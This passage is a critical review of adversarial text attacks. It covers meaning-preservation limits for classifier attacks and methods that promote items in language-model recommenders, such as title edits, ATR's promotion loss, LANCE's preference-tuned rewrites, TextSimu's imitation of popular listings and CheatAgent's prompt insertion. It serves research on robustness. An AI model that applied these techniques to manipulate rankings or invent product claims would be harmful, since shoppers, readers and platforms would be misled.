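To compare encoders, Herel and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and people judged that the meaning had survived. Five annotators rated up to 100 sentence pairs per setting from 1 to 4, and an average of 2.5 or more counted as preserved meaning. The new encoder raised this human-checked success rate by a factor of 1.2 to 5.1, although slightly fewer attacks fooled the classifier than with the Universal Sentence Encoder on all four datasets. The human-checked rate probably rose because TextFooler stops at the first text that fools the classifier, so if the encoder blocks a bad candidate, the search continues and may find a good one.

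They also tested the new encoder in the stricter attack of Morris and colleagues. The table gives the human-checked success rates:

| Dataset | TextFooler, Universal Sentence Encoder | TextFooler, new encoder | Stricter attack, new encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 41.5% | 61.4% | 11.8% |
| Hate speech tweets | 27.0% | 45.9% | 9.8% |
| Offensive tweets | 20.4% | 30.7% | 9.1% |
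| Yelp reviews | 7.2% | 36.7% | 4.5% |

Even with the better encoder, the stricter limits removed between 70% and 88% of the real successes. People had accepted the meaning of these texts, so the strict limits must have rejected many good attacks along with the bad ones. The result therefore does not support the full size of the drop that Morris and colleagues found. On Rotten Tomatoes, TextFooler with the old encoder fooled the classifier on 96.4% of reviews. With the new encoder, 61.4% of reviews had an attack with an acceptable meaning. By this standard, preserving meaning lowers the success rate by about 35 percentage points, less than half the drop in the 2020 experiment.

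But the standard is lenient. An average of 2.5 is the midpoint of the scale, and annotators were told to ignore typos and grammar and judge whether the two texts had a "similar" meaning. Morris and colleagues had warned that people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words. A rater who also cared about fluency would have accepted fewer texts. The true effect on these reviews probably lies between the two estimates.

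The factor of 5.1 is the least reliable part of the result. It comes from Yelp, and one of the seven classifiers inside the encoder was trained on Yelp reviews. The Yelp figures are also hard to reconcile with the claim by Herel and colleagues that up to 70% of attack texts should be discarded. If 90.5% of attacks fooled the classifier and only 7.2% were real successes, about 92% of the texts that fooled it would have to be discarded. On the other three datasets, the gain with TextFooler was a factor of 1.2 to 1.7.

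The trade-off still appears in this test, though a poor encoder can make it look much steeper than it is. An encoder trained to separate praise from complaint may help less with product listings, where the important differences are often in brand, size or compatible model.

### How researchers choose the limits

The simplest way to choose a limit is to reuse one from earlier work. A study that uses TextFooler as published keeps its word-similarity threshold of 0.5, which human ratings later showed to be too loose. Round numbers can also be too loose, because their strictness depends on the encoder. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* gives a minimum SBERT similarity of 0.80 as an example in its formal description of the attack. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, that limit would let "so bad" replace "so good". Reused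 limits usually make attacks look more successful than they would be if the text had to keep its meaning.

Calibrating limits with human ratings is better, but the result depends on the raters' task. The judges in the 2020 study saw both versions with the changes highlighted, while a shopper sees only one, so a limit set this way may be stricter than an attacker needs. The ratings are also noisy, with only about half of the ten judges choosing the most common answer on a typical example. The limits may not suit other texts, since the thresholds that met the target on movie reviews gave an average of 3.94 on Yelp, just short of it. Herel and colleagues reused 400 human-rated pairs from the 2020 study to select their classifiers, so any bias in those ratings carries over to their encoder.

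Researchers usually choose penalty weights by searching over several values. If they pick the value with the highest attack success, they will tend to pick a low weight and report results with poor text quality. Sadrizadeh and colleagues reduced this bias by considering success, similarity and fluency together. However, they tuned on the first 1,000 sentences of the test set used for their main results, so those results may be slightly optimistic. Guo and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing their similarity weight on held-out data.

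An attacker can also set a limit with a detector, accepting any text that a particular program passes. The attack's output then passes that program by design. Under the new limits of Morris and colleagues, the share of texts with added grammar errors fell to 0% on every dataset, but the attack had used the same grammar checker to reject candidates. People could still pick out altered reviews somewhat better than chance. The checker also worked less well on the movie reviews, which were already in lower case and split into tokens. A fair test would use a detector that the attack did not use.

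### What carries over to ranking

Tighter limits also lower attack success against recommenders, because they leave the attacker fewer options whatever the goal. The same methods apply, such as filtering finished texts at several thresholds and matching attacks on success before comparing text quality. The size of the drop will probably differ, for three reasons.

First, a classifier attack is valid only if the correct answer stays the same. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and the classifier switched from positive to negative, which was arguably right. Tighter limits remove cases like this, which accounts for some of the measured fall in attack success. A recommender has no correct answer to preserve, so if a seller renames a toy and more people see it, the attack has worked even if the new name is misleading. Limits on meaning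 in recommender studies are a proxy for the risk of complaints or removal, and an attack that violates one does not automatically fail.

The second reason is that TextFooler can stop as soon as the label flips, while a seller can reach more users by changing the text further. Translation is closer to ranking because a translation can get steadily worse. But the success of an attack on translation still depends on one output for one sentence, whereas an item's exposure depends on thousands of users and on the scores of competing items.

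The effect of a limit also depends on the length of the text. In movie reviews averaging about 20 words, the new limits cut the share of changed words from 18.9% to 11.1%. In a six-word title, one replacement changes 17% of the words. A sentence threshold of 0.98, set on reviews, might allow no replacements in many titles.

A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 experiments that vary only the text limit on a recommender, though one may exist. The nearest results compare different attack methods. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* plots the share of users who see the target item in their top 50 against how closely its new title matches the old one, for beauty products, books and games. PUDA promoted items most, while other methods often kept titles closer to the originals but achieved little or unstable promotion. That pattern fits a trade-off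 between promotion and similarity to the original title, but the methods differ in how they search as well as in how much they change the titles.

*CheatAgent* (2025) compares attack methods under the same limit. It attacks recommenders built on large language models by inserting text into their prompts to make recommendations worse for users. All the methods had high similarity scores, which the paper attributes mainly to the shared cap on the size of the insertions. This is a fair way to rank attacks at one limit, but measuring how much exposure a platform would prevent by tightening its rules would require repeating the attack at several limits on the same items.

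## Experiments that change a few words in item titles

Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest test of small edits on recommenders. They attacked four recommenders built on language models (Recformer, P5, TALLRec and CoLLM) using Amazon data on sports goods, beauty products and toys. In each dataset, they picked a random 10% of items (about 1,200 to 1,800) as targets and changed only their titles. They ran the four small-edit attacks described earlier, which use the recommender's own scores to choose their changes. They also ran two baselines that ignore those scores. One adds stock words of praise to the end of a title, and the other asks GPT-3.5 to make the title more attractive.

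### Exposure and similarity on Recformer

Recformer allows the cleanest comparison because it can rank the whole catalogue. The table covers the pretrained version, which had no extra training on the dataset under attack. Each cell shows the relative change in exposure, the mean cosine similarity to the original title and the mean perplexity. Before any titles were changed, the average target item appeared in the top 50 for 0.28% of users in sports, 0.46% in beauty and 0.44% in toys.

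| Title | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | –, 1.000, 2,159 | –, 1.000, 612 | –, 1.000, 4,060 |
| Added praise | −14.4%, 0.896, 4,377 | −15.2%, 0.939, 1,190 | 0.0%, 0.880, 7,874 |
| GPT-3.5 rewrite | +3.9%, 0.794, 1,771 | +27.2%, 0.822, 502 | +24.7%, 0.793, 1,967 |
| PuncAttack | +303.3%, 0.857, 2,411 | +260.8%, 0.881, 1,018 | +182.9%, 0.862, 3,748 |
| BertAttack | +385.8%, 0.850, 7,760 | +490.0%, 0.863, 1,764 | +215.6%, 0.854, 10,363 |
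| TextFooler | +448.2%, 0.758, 2,071 | +520.4%, 0.816, 961 | +408.8%, 0.714, 3,702 |
| DeepWordBug | +427.2%, 0.702, 5,595 | +365.4%, 0.806, 2,262 | +263.5%, 0.697, 8,581 |

Three of the small-edit attacks show a trade-off between exposure and similarity to the original titles. On every dataset, PuncAttack keeps titles closest to the originals and gains the least exposure, TextFooler changes them most and gains the most, and BertAttack comes in between. The amount of similarity lost for extra exposure varies a lot, though. On beauty products, BertAttack reaches 2.71% of users and PuncAttack 1.65%, but BertAttack's cosine similarity is only 0.018 lower. TextFooler's exposure is just 0.14 percentage points higher than BertAttack's, and its cosine similarity is another 0.047 lower. On toys, most of the extra exposure comes from switching from BertAttack to TextFooler, which lowers cosine similarity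 by 0.14.

DeepWordBug doesn't fit the pattern. TextFooler beats it on both measures, and so does BertAttack on beauty products. This is probably because language models break a misspelt word into unfamiliar fragments, which moves the title's embedding a long way without moving it towards many users. The low cosine similarity may also overestimate the loss of meaning. Changing "People" to "ePople" in the Little People title raised exposure to 7.01%, almost the same as changing it to "Inhabitants", and a shopper would still understand the title, though they would notice the typo. A language model told to correct titles removes most of DeepWordBug's gain.

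Some word swaps damage the meaning more than a typo would. TextFooler changed "Fisher-Price Fun-2-Learn Smart Tablet" to "Fisher-Price Fun-2-Learn Canny Table", which raised the item's exposure from 0.76% to 7.68%, but the new title describes a different product. It also made a much smaller change, from "Socks" to "Sock" in the title of a pair of yoga socks, and exposure rose from 0.17% to 1.11%. Some items can therefore gain a lot of exposure from a change that few people would notice, even if the average item can't.

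### What the averages leave out

TextFooler changed an average of 3.4 words per toy title, and the ROUGE overlap with the originals fell to 0.51, so the edits were not always small.

The attacks also ran under different limits. TextFooler had to meet a minimum similarity for each word and for the whole title. BertAttack only had to meet a minimum for the whole title and could replace every word. A character-level recipe in the appendix allows an edit distance of 30 characters, although the yoga sock title has only 40. These limits, rather than the search methods, may explain some of the differences in the table.

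TextFooler's minimum similarity for the whole title was 0.84 on an angular scale, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.88. The mean cosine in the results is lower, between 0.71 and 0.82, so Zhang and colleagues probably measured it with a different encoder from the one used to enforce the minimum.

Most titles probably fell short of the attack's goal. The search stops when a title gains five percentage points of exposure, but TextFooler's mean gain on sports goods was 1.27 points. Unless many titles lost exposure, no more than about a quarter can have gained five points. The search continues on titles that fall short, so these titles may lower the average similarity as well as the average gain. Separate figures for titles that reached the goal would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only combined averages.

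The gains also seem to apply to a seller who acts alone. If all the sports titles changed by TextFooler had been in the catalogue together, they would have filled about 57% of all recommendation slots. That is hard to reconcile with recommendation accuracy, which barely changed, so Zhang and colleagues probably measured exposure one changed title at a time. If many sellers used the attack at once, they would compete for the same slots and each would gain less.

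### Why perplexity misleads for product titles

TextFooler was the most effective of the four small-edit attacks on sports goods, and its titles also had the lowest perplexity. But they weren't necessarily the most fluent. A product title has little grammar to help a language model predict the next word, so even unaltered titles score between 612 and 4,060. Perplexity differs more between product categories than it changes under many of the attacks. An average unaltered toy title has a higher perplexity than an average beauty title after any of the attacks, so a filter set to accept the toy title would also accept the altered beauty title.

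Perplexity sometimes falls when an attack makes a title less fluent. PuncAttack inserts punctuation into words, as in "P-eople", yet it lowered the mean perplexity of toy titles from 4,060 to 3,748. This may be because punctuation splits a rare word into short pieces that are each easier to predict. A few extreme titles could also have dominated the mean. If nine titles have a perplexity of 500 and a tenth has 20,000, the mean is 2,450, and a change to the tenth can hide changes in the other nine. A median would be less sensitive to such outliers.

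Perplexity can also improve when a title loses information. GPT-3.5 rewrote the Fisher-Price title as "Interactive Learning Tablet for Kids", which reads smoothly but drops the brand and the product name. The model's rewrites lowered mean perplexity on all three datasets, by more than half on the toys dataset.

How BertAttack compares with TextFooler depends on the measure. BertAttack preserves titles better on every dataset when measured by cosine similarity, but its titles have far worse perplexity. The cosine results fit the expected trade-off for three of the attacks, while the perplexity results show no consistent order.

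### Words of praise did not help

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Recformer, added praise lowered exposure for sports goods and beauty products and left it unchanged for toys, while roughly doubling perplexity on all three datasets. After fine-tuning on each dataset, praise lowered Recformer's exposure on all three, by 5% to 16%. These results don't support their claim that even simple word insertion can increase exposure. The only gains were small rises in predicted interest, 3.3% for toys on P5 and 0.6% for sports goods on TALLRec.

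Generic praise may make an item less similar to the products in a user's history. Unlike the search-based attacks, this baseline also does not check its changes against the recommender's scores.

### P5, TALLRec and CoLLM

The next table covers two of the other three recommenders. It lists purchasing propensity (the average predicted probability) before and after each attack, then the cosine similarity to the original title.

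| Recommender, dataset | Before | PuncAttack | BertAttack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P5, sports | 35.1% | 39.3%, 0.842 | 41.9%, 0.823 | 42.8%, 0.688 | 41.5%, 0.637 |
| P5, beauty | 8.2% | 20.7%, 0.828 | 29.6%, 0.821 | 25.0%, 0.683 | 23.2%, 0.640 |
| P5, toys | 26.1% | 42.5%, 0.860 | 46.5%, 0.855 | 52.5%, 0.733 | 49.9%, 0.642 |
| TALLRec, sports | 4.0% | 9.0%, 0.854 | 9.6%, 0.848 | 10.9%, 0.686 | 10.7%, 0.643 |
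| TALLRec, beauty | 5.7% | 14.8%, 0.864 | 16.4%, 0.852 | 17.2%, 0.736 | 16.1%, 0.674 |
| TALLRec, toys | 55.5% | 66.2%, 0.865 | 68.0%, 0.874 | 71.0%, 0.729 | 67.9%, 0.650 |

The order of PuncAttack, BertAttack and TextFooler holds in four of the six rows. The exceptions are beauty products on P5, where BertAttack beats TextFooler on both measures, and toys on TALLRec, where it beats PuncAttack on both. DeepWordBug does worse than TextFooler on both measures in every row.

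The appendix table for CoLLM repeats every number in the P5 table, which must be an error. A separate comparison with fake-user attacks gives different and more plausible values for CoLLM. In that comparison, TextFooler raised the average probability from 57.8% to 65.6% for sports goods, from 22.5% to 38.7% for beauty products and from 38.4% to 57.6% for toys. These results support the claim that the attack works on CoLLM, but without similarity scores they can't show how much it altered the text.

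Zhang and colleagues also attacked news titles on a fine-tuned Recformer. The attacks raised exposure from 0.72% to between 2.66% (DeepWordBug) and 4.56% (TextFooler). These results also lack similarity scores.

### Popular items and fine-tuned recommenders

To test whether an item's popularity matters, Zhang and colleagues attacked the 150 most popular and 150 least popular items in each dataset. The popular items gained more exposure than the unpopular ones with every attack on every dataset, but always less than twice as much. With TextFooler on beauty products, for example, popular items gained 2.4 percentage points and unpopular items gained 1.5.

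Popular items kept their meaning better than unpopular ones in nine of the twelve comparisons, so the effect is less consistent than Zhang and colleagues suggest. The largest difference is for TextFooler on sports goods, where the mean cosine similarity is 0.82 for popular items and 0.72 for unpopular ones. For DeepWordBug on toys, the order reverses, with 0.67 for popular items and 0.72 for unpopular ones.

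Popular items appear in many users' histories, so their titles probably start closer to the average user's vector. If so, they would need less change to enter a list, like the items near the cut-off in the earlier worked example. The paper doesn't report the two groups' starting exposure, so its results can't confirm this.

Fine-tuning made Recformer harder to attack. Exposure after the attack was lower in all twelve comparisons, although the difference was negligible for BertAttack on toys. TextFooler's relative gain fell from 448% to 312% on sports goods, from 520% to 337% on beauty products and from 409% to 303% on toys.

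On beauty products, all four attacks also had lower similarity after fine-tuning, so the attacker got less exposure while changing titles more. For example, TextFooler's mean cosine fell from 0.816 to 0.758. On sports goods, three of the four attacks kept titles closer to the originals after fine-tuning, which contradicts the general claim by Zhang and colleagues that attacks on fine-tuned models preserve meaning less well. The attacks may have made lighter edits there, since they also gained less exposure.

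GPT-3.5 rewrites were much less effective after the recommender was fine-tuned. On beauty products, they raised exposure by 27% before fine-tuning but lowered it by 18% afterward. A platform with its own purchase data would normally train on it, so the fine-tuned results better indicate what a seller could expect.

### A second paper found almost no effect

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Text Simulation Attack Against ID-Free Recommender Systems*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about small edits. In a preliminary test on beauty products, they used TextFooler and TextBugger, which combines typos with word swaps, to attack MoRec and UniSRec, two recommenders that represent items by their text instead of item IDs. The target items had almost no chance of being recommended before the attacks, and their hit ratio in the top 50 was still no more than 0.1% afterward. TextFooler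 had reached 2.84% on beauty products in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues explain that these attacks target tasks such as text classification, and that a recommender's encoding largely ignores such minor changes. Their main experiment casts doubt on the second part. It adds two recommenders, including Recformer, and an attack from the paper by Zhang and colleagues that they call TextRecAttack. The hit ratios for beauty products were:

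| Recommender | TextFooler | TextRecAttack |
|---|---|---|
| MoRec | 0.04% | 0.46% |
| ZESRec | 0.06% | 0.68% |
| UniSRec | 0.08% | 1.03% |
| Recformer | 0.12% | 2.94% |

The goal function is the best-supported explanation for this difference. The original TextFooler searches for words that change a classifier's label, and Zhang and colleagues adapted it to search for words that raise exposure. If Wang and colleagues ran it without that adaptation, its search would not have favored words that suit users. Wang and colleagues' result for TextRecAttack on Recformer is close to the 2.84% that Zhang and colleagues reported for the adapted TextFooler. But TextRecAttack may also have changed more words, and the comparison includes no similarity scores to check this.

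A transfer test by Zhang and colleagues supports the same explanation. They gave Recformer titles that TextFooler had tuned for TALLRec or CoLLM, and exposure fell on all three datasets, from 0.20% to about 0.10% on sports goods. Titles tuned for Recformer also lowered the interest that TALLRec and CoLLM predicted. Titles did transfer between TALLRec and CoLLM, which share an underlying language model. An edit that promotes an item on one recommender can therefore demote it on another, so a search guided by the wrong score could easily achieve nothing.

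The choice of victim model also matters, but less. Wang and colleagues found that TextFooler's hit ratio was three times as high on Recformer as on MoRec, and TextRecAttack's was about six times as high. They attribute this to how heavily each recommender relies on text. But even on Recformer, where Zhang and colleagues had their highest gains, TextFooler's hit ratio was only 0.12%.

The popularity results suggest that low starting exposure could make the targets harder to promote. But it can't explain most of the gap, because TextRecAttack promoted items in the same experiment to 2.94%.

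Text length is a plausible factor, but neither paper tests it. Zhang and colleagues edited only titles, while an example from Wang and colleagues combines a soap's title and description, about 40 words in all. Changing three or four words would alter less than a tenth of that text. To measure the effect of length, researchers would need to run the same attack on the same items with and without their descriptions.

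### Newer tests on unpopular items

Two 2026 papers suggest that a suitable goal function isn't always enough for an attack to succeed. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* used the public code from Zhang and colleagues to run the same four attacks on SPRec, another recommender built on a language model. On beauty products, the hit ratio for the five unpopular targets was 0.032% before the attacks. DeepWordBug left it unchanged, and the other three attacks lowered it to between 0.016% and 0.024%. On Steam, a dataset of video games, all four attacks raised the hit ratio, but only from 0.084% to at most 0.127%.

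These targets were harder to promote partly because the beauty catalogue had 54,542 items, compared with 12,101 in the data that Zhang and colleagues used. The average item therefore had less than a quarter of the exposure before any attack. The recommender also trained on the changed titles, and an edit tuned to one version of a model may not work on the next. The hit ratios are so low that a few users can change the result, since 0.032% of 40,226 users is about 13 people.

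*VENOMREC* (2026) tested the four attacks on VIP5, a recommender that uses both text and images. The targets came from the least popular fifth of each catalogue and had no exposure before the attacks. In the setting with some task-specific training, TextFooler's measured effect depended heavily on how much of the recommendation list was counted. It put sports items in the top ten for 0.04% of users and in the top 20 for 6.8%. For toys, the figures were 2.2% and 12.2%.

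The larger figures don't isolate the effect of text, because every attack in the comparison also controlled 0.1% of users. On sports goods, the three attacks that used only fake interactions put target items in the top 20 for between 6.8% and 11.9% of users, matching or beating TextFooler. On toys, TextFooler beat all three, so the changed titles probably helped there. *VENOMREC* attributes the weakness of text-only attacks to the unchanged product image, which still shows what the item is.

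## Experiments that rewrite whole item descriptions and news items

A seller can use a language model to write a whole new item description in seconds. This gives the seller far more texts to choose from than small edits do. Facts are also easier to lose, because the model has to reproduce them in the new text.

### How ATR trains a model to promote items

Oh and colleagues named their attack ATR. Its main version trains a small language model in two phases. In the first phase, the model trains on every description in the dataset, so that it learns how book blurbs, for example, usually sound. In the second, it trains on two losses at once:

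training loss = text-generation loss + λ × promotion loss

The text-generation loss is the ordinary training loss of a language model. It is low when the model predicts the words of real descriptions well. The promotion loss compares the target item's score with the highest score that the same user gives to any item:

promotion loss = Σ max(highest score − target's score + 0.01, 0), summed over sampled users and target items

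If a recommender predicts a rating of 4.8 for a user's favourite book and 4.3 for the target, the pair adds 0.51 to the loss, which is the 0.5 gap plus a margin of 0.01. The pair adds nothing once the target exceeds the recorded maximum by that margin, so training stops promoting the target to users who already have it at the top. Oh et al. preferred this to maximising the score, because maximising could overfit the model by raising scores that are already high enough. The weight λ multiplies the promotion term here, so raising it has the opposite effect to raising the penalty weight in earlier sections.

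Neither loss compares a rewrite with the original description. The text-generation loss rewards typical description language, which a fluent description of a different book would also have. The model generates no rewrites during this training because choosing words would block the gradients. ATR instead applies the promotion loss to the model's embeddings of the target's text and writes the new text after training.

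The rewrite is linked to the item through the model's input. One version uses OPT-350M, which takes the original description as input and then generates text freely. Another uses POINTER, which extracts keywords from the original and has to build the new text around them. The in-context version doesn't train the model that writes the text. It prompts Llama-2-Chat-7B to rewrite the description, with a few of ATR's earlier rewrites as examples.

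### ATR's ranking results

Oh and colleagues used the first 100 words of each description and chose 1% of the items as targets. The table gives the targets' average rank, with their share of all top-20 slots in brackets. "Full access" means the attacker trained against the real recommender, and "black-box" means it trained against a local copy.

| Text | Books, HybridMF | Books, UniSRec | Electronics, HybridMF |
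|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 542.5 (10.9%) | 552.1 (8.8%) | 871.6 (7.5%) |
| Free writing, full access | 366.0 (55.9%) | 394.8 (18.0%) | 539.9 (65.5%) |
| Keywords kept, full access | 464.7 (44.8%) | 443.3 (10.7%) | 951.7 (16.1%) |
| Free writing, black-box | 385.0 (55.2%) | 456.5 (14.7%) | 726.5 (36.6%) |
| Keywords kept, black-box | 380.7 (55.3%) | 523.7 (11.4%) | 945.9 (13.7%) |
| In-context | 536.1 (35.7%) | 433.0 (16.2%) | 614.5 (67.2%) |

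When the attacker had full access to HybridMF, the book results seem to show a trade-off between promoting the targets and preserving meaning and fluency. Rewriting the text freely promoted the targets most. Keeping the keywords cut the gain by more than half, and the in-context version, which produced the most fluent text, barely changed the average rank.

The other results don't follow this order. On UniSRec, the in-context version did slightly better than the keyword version with full access. In the black-box test on HybridMF, the keyword version reached 380.7, which is better than free writing in the same setting and far better than the 464.7 the keyword version reached with full access. An attacker with more information shouldn't do worse, so 464.7 can't be the best an attack with this constraint can achieve. Oh and colleagues suggest that the local copy gives more weight to text, which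 would give the training a stronger signal.

They also write that the black-box versions promote items more than the in-context version does. By average rank, this is true for HybridMF on books and films, but not on electronics. It is also false for the other three recommenders on books, where the in-context version beat both black-box versions, though by only about one place on AMR. For a seller without access to the recommender, the in-context version was therefore often the most effective as well as the most fluent. However, it depends on examples from a fine-tuned model, and if that model was trained with full access to the recommender, the in-context version benefits from that access too.

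The gap between 464.7 and 366.0 also can't be attributed only to the requirement to keep keywords, because POINTER is a smaller model than OPT-350M and generates text differently. Measuring the effect of that requirement would take a comparison of the same model with and without it.

The top-20 shares probably overstate what a seller could gain. The dataset has about 10,000 books, yet the unaltered targets averaged around 550th place on all four recommenders and filled about a tenth of the top-20 slots. Roughly 100 random targets in a pool of 1,100 books would have an average rank of about 550 and a share of 9%, so the study probably ranked the targets against a sample of the catalogue. If so, the change in average rank from 542.5 to 366.0 moved the average target from the middle of the pool to the top third. The targets would then fill far fewer slots if ranked against every book.

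### What ATR's tests show about text quality

Oh and colleagues tried λ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1.0 and chose 1.0, the strongest promotion weight. They describe the ranking results as fairly stable when λ changes. Their plots for other settings cover the keyword version on HybridMF and show only average rank and top-20 share. A weight of 0.01 might have promoted the targets almost as well and produced better text, or λ might have little effect on either. A plot of text quality against λ would have distinguished these possibilities and provided a rough trade-off curve for this attack.

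Training with only the first phase, which teaches the style of the catalogue, slightly worsened the target books' average rank, from 542.5 to 550.5. Training with only the second phase improved it to 398.0. Typical description language was therefore not enough to raise the average rank, although it doubled the target books' share of the top 20.

Oh and colleagues report text quality in a bar chart, which shows a BERTScore of around 0.8, and they conclude that the attack preserved the meaning of the originals. Their examples support this conclusion less well. The free-writing version added phrases such as "best romance books". The in-context version, by their own account, often produced descriptions unrelated to the item. For one book, it described a young woman's journey because it treated the author as the main character. A later section covers how realistic a small panel of readers found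 the free-writing version's text.

### LANCE learns from rewrites that worked

News recommenders depend heavily on text because most articles are too new to have a history of clicks. *LANCE* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of the same name on three news recommenders, tested with articles from MIND, a public dataset from Microsoft News. GPT-4o first rewrites each of 3,000 training articles in five writing styles, three sentiments and six author personas. The researchers then check where the recommender ranks each version. A rewrite counts as a success if it moves an article into the top K places, and as a failure if it doesn't improve the rank.

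They use these pairs to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation, which makes the model more likely than before to write the successful version and less likely to write the failed one. The fine-tuned model can then rewrite new articles without querying the recommender again.

ATR's promotion loss works on embeddings, so the final text may be clumsy. LANCE is trained on finished texts that GPT-4o wrote, and nearly all of these are fluent whether they succeed or fail, so the training is unlikely to make the writing worse. LANCE has no separate loss for text quality, and only an instruction to keep the article's core information protects its meaning.

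Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on 300 other articles. NAML reads each article's title and abstract, while NRMS reads only the title. The plain rewrites in the table come from language models that were not trained on which rewrites rise in the ranking.

| Text | NAML: rank | Perplexity | BERTScore | NRMS: rank | Perplexity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21,001 | 144.3 | – | 20,970 | 257.1 | – |
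| Plain GPT-4o | 22,193 | 124.3 | 0.660 | 22,901 | 223.7 | 0.652 |
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 22,304 | 145.9 | 0.678 | 22,692 | 290.5 | 0.687 |
| Plain Llama-3.1 | 21,828 | 74.6 | 0.660 | 22,153 | 200.4 | 0.647 |
| ATR | 20,604 | 179.7 | 0.636 | 21,182 | 323.9 | 0.657 |
| LANCE | 18,125 | 79.6 | 0.649 | 18,677 | 195.8 | 0.649 |

On NAML, LANCE improved the average rank by 2,876 places and perplexity fell by almost half, while ATR improved the rank by 397 places and raised perplexity. Zhao and colleagues attribute ATR's less natural text to its promotion loss. However, ATR used a model with 350 million parameters (OPT-350M) and LANCE used one with eight billion, so some of the difference in perplexity probably comes from model size. Measuring the perplexity of a plain rewrite by OPT-350M would have shown how much.

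On NAML, all seven plain rewrites that the study tested, including some that used popular articles as context, stayed slightly closer to the originals than LANCE did, as measured by BERTScore, but each had a worse average rank than the unaltered articles. This is consistent with a trade-off between closeness and promotion. The pattern is weaker on NRMS, where some plain rewrites had a higher BERTScore than LANCE and others a lower one, and none promoted the articles on average.

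A plain rewrite can still help an individual article. On NAML, average ranks worsened but exposure rose with every language model. Zhao and colleagues explain that unguided rewriting makes some articles climb a long way while others fall. A publisher who could see the results and keep only the good ones would benefit.

The exposure gains are small in absolute terms. With LANCE, the study's exposure figure for NAML rises from 0.29 to 0.79. This figure is 50 times the share of top-50 slots that the targets fill, so it is probably the average number of target articles in a user's top 50, counting all 300 targets together. If so, the average target appears in about 0.1% of lists before the attack and 0.26% after it. An average rank of 18,125 is also still far from the top 50.

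Some of the attack carries over to other recommenders. A version trained on rewrites that worked against the recommender LSTUR improved the average rank on NAML to 20,018, a gain about a third as large as that from training on NAML itself. The version trained on NAML did almost as well against LSTUR as the version trained on LSTUR.

Rewrites with a negative or neutral tone succeeded more often than positive ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to curiosity and clicks, but no user clicked on these rewrites, and the recommender's parameters stayed fixed. More likely, the negative versions resembled articles that users had clicked on in the training data. A more negative tone is a change readers would care about, but it may barely lower an article's BERTScore.

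The paper opens with an example of such an attack, which rewrites the headline "New Study Suggests Moderate Coffee Consumption May Benefit Heart Health" as "New Discovery: Drinking Coffee Can Save Your Heart!" The topic stays the same, but a cautious finding becomes a promise.

### TextSimu copies popular items

Wang and colleagues, whose small-edit attacks on beauty products had almost no effect, built a rewriting attack called TextSimu that doesn't query the recommender. It is based on the idea that the text of popular items already appeals to many users. The attacker finds the 50 popular items whose text is closest to the target's, extracts their most characteristic keywords, and picks the closest item as the example to imitate. GPT-4 then plays several sales experts with different personalities, who each rewrite the target's description to resemble that item's and discuss the drafts until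 they agree on a final version.

In the terms of the earlier worked example, choosing the most similar popular item keeps the turn towards the average user short.

The table compares the share of users who had the target in their top 50 under ATR and TextSimu.

| Recommender | Beauty: ATR, TextSimu | Instruments: ATR, TextSimu | Office: ATR, TextSimu |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoRec | 0.87%, 2.64% | 0.84%, 1.50% | 0.35%, 0.64% |
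| ZESRec | 0.97%, 3.56% | 0.75%, 2.54% | 0.55%, 0.77% |
| UniSRec | 3.14%, 7.03% | 2.13%, 5.05% | 0.64%, 0.98% |
| Recformer | 5.88%, 9.13% | 3.45%, 6.53% | 0.76%, 1.20% |

TextSimu did better in every test. It also used GPT-4, a much more capable writer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from imitating popular items.

Access to the recommender added little. Wang and colleagues trained three smaller models, including Llama-3-8B, using the recommender's scores. For beauty products on Recformer, their rewrites reached 8.78% to 8.91% of users, compared with 8.43% to 8.77% for the same models without access and 9.13% for GPT-4, also without access. On the other recommenders, the best models with access did slightly better than GPT-4.

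The study doesn't measure similarity, perplexity or fluency, so its results can't be placed on a trade-off curve. It includes one complete example, a three-pack of Suave lavender soap. The original text mentions aloe vera, vitamin E and the scent. The rewrite was modeled on a popular French soap described in its listing as artisanal and quad-milled, and one of the simulated experts suggested adding details about quad-milling. The final text describes the Suave soap as handcrafted, quad-milled, eco-friendly and gentle on the skin's natural oils, although the original supports none of these claims.

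Wang and colleagues conclude that the rewrite kept the core information and matched the original intent. It kept the brand, the size and the ingredients, but it also applied a statement about how one company makes its soap to another company's product. This kind of error follows from the method, because the attack rewrites an item's description to resemble the description of a different item. In their test of the attack's components, adding the keywords improved promotion only a little, which suggests that a seller could avoid some of these errors by leaving the keywords out, with little loss of promotion. The rewrite could still copy claims from the popular item's description.

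### PUDA adds a similarity check and fake users

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* says that attacks that imitate popular items often distort what an item is or add misleading descriptions, which makes them easy for users and moderators to spot. The soap example supports the first part of this criticism, but the paper doesn't test whether users and moderators can easily spot these attacks. It also doesn't compare its own attack with TextSimu or ATR.

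The paper's own attack, PUDA, also uses imitation. It uses GPT-4o to analyze the titles of popular items, and of less popular items that the recommender still suggests often, and then to rewrite the target's title in their style. The new title has to keep the item's name and should pass the two similarity thresholds described earlier. For books and games, which have shorter titles than beauty products, the paper lowers the lexical threshold from 0.7 to 0.3.

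These limits may not always hold. For example, PUDA changed "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" to "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". If "Long-Wearing" counts as one word, the titles share five of eleven distinct words, a lexical similarity of 0.45, well below the 0.7 that the paper requires for beauty products. Either the attack ran out of attempts and returned its best title anyway, or its software split "Waterproof" into two words, which would raise the similarity to exactly 0.7.

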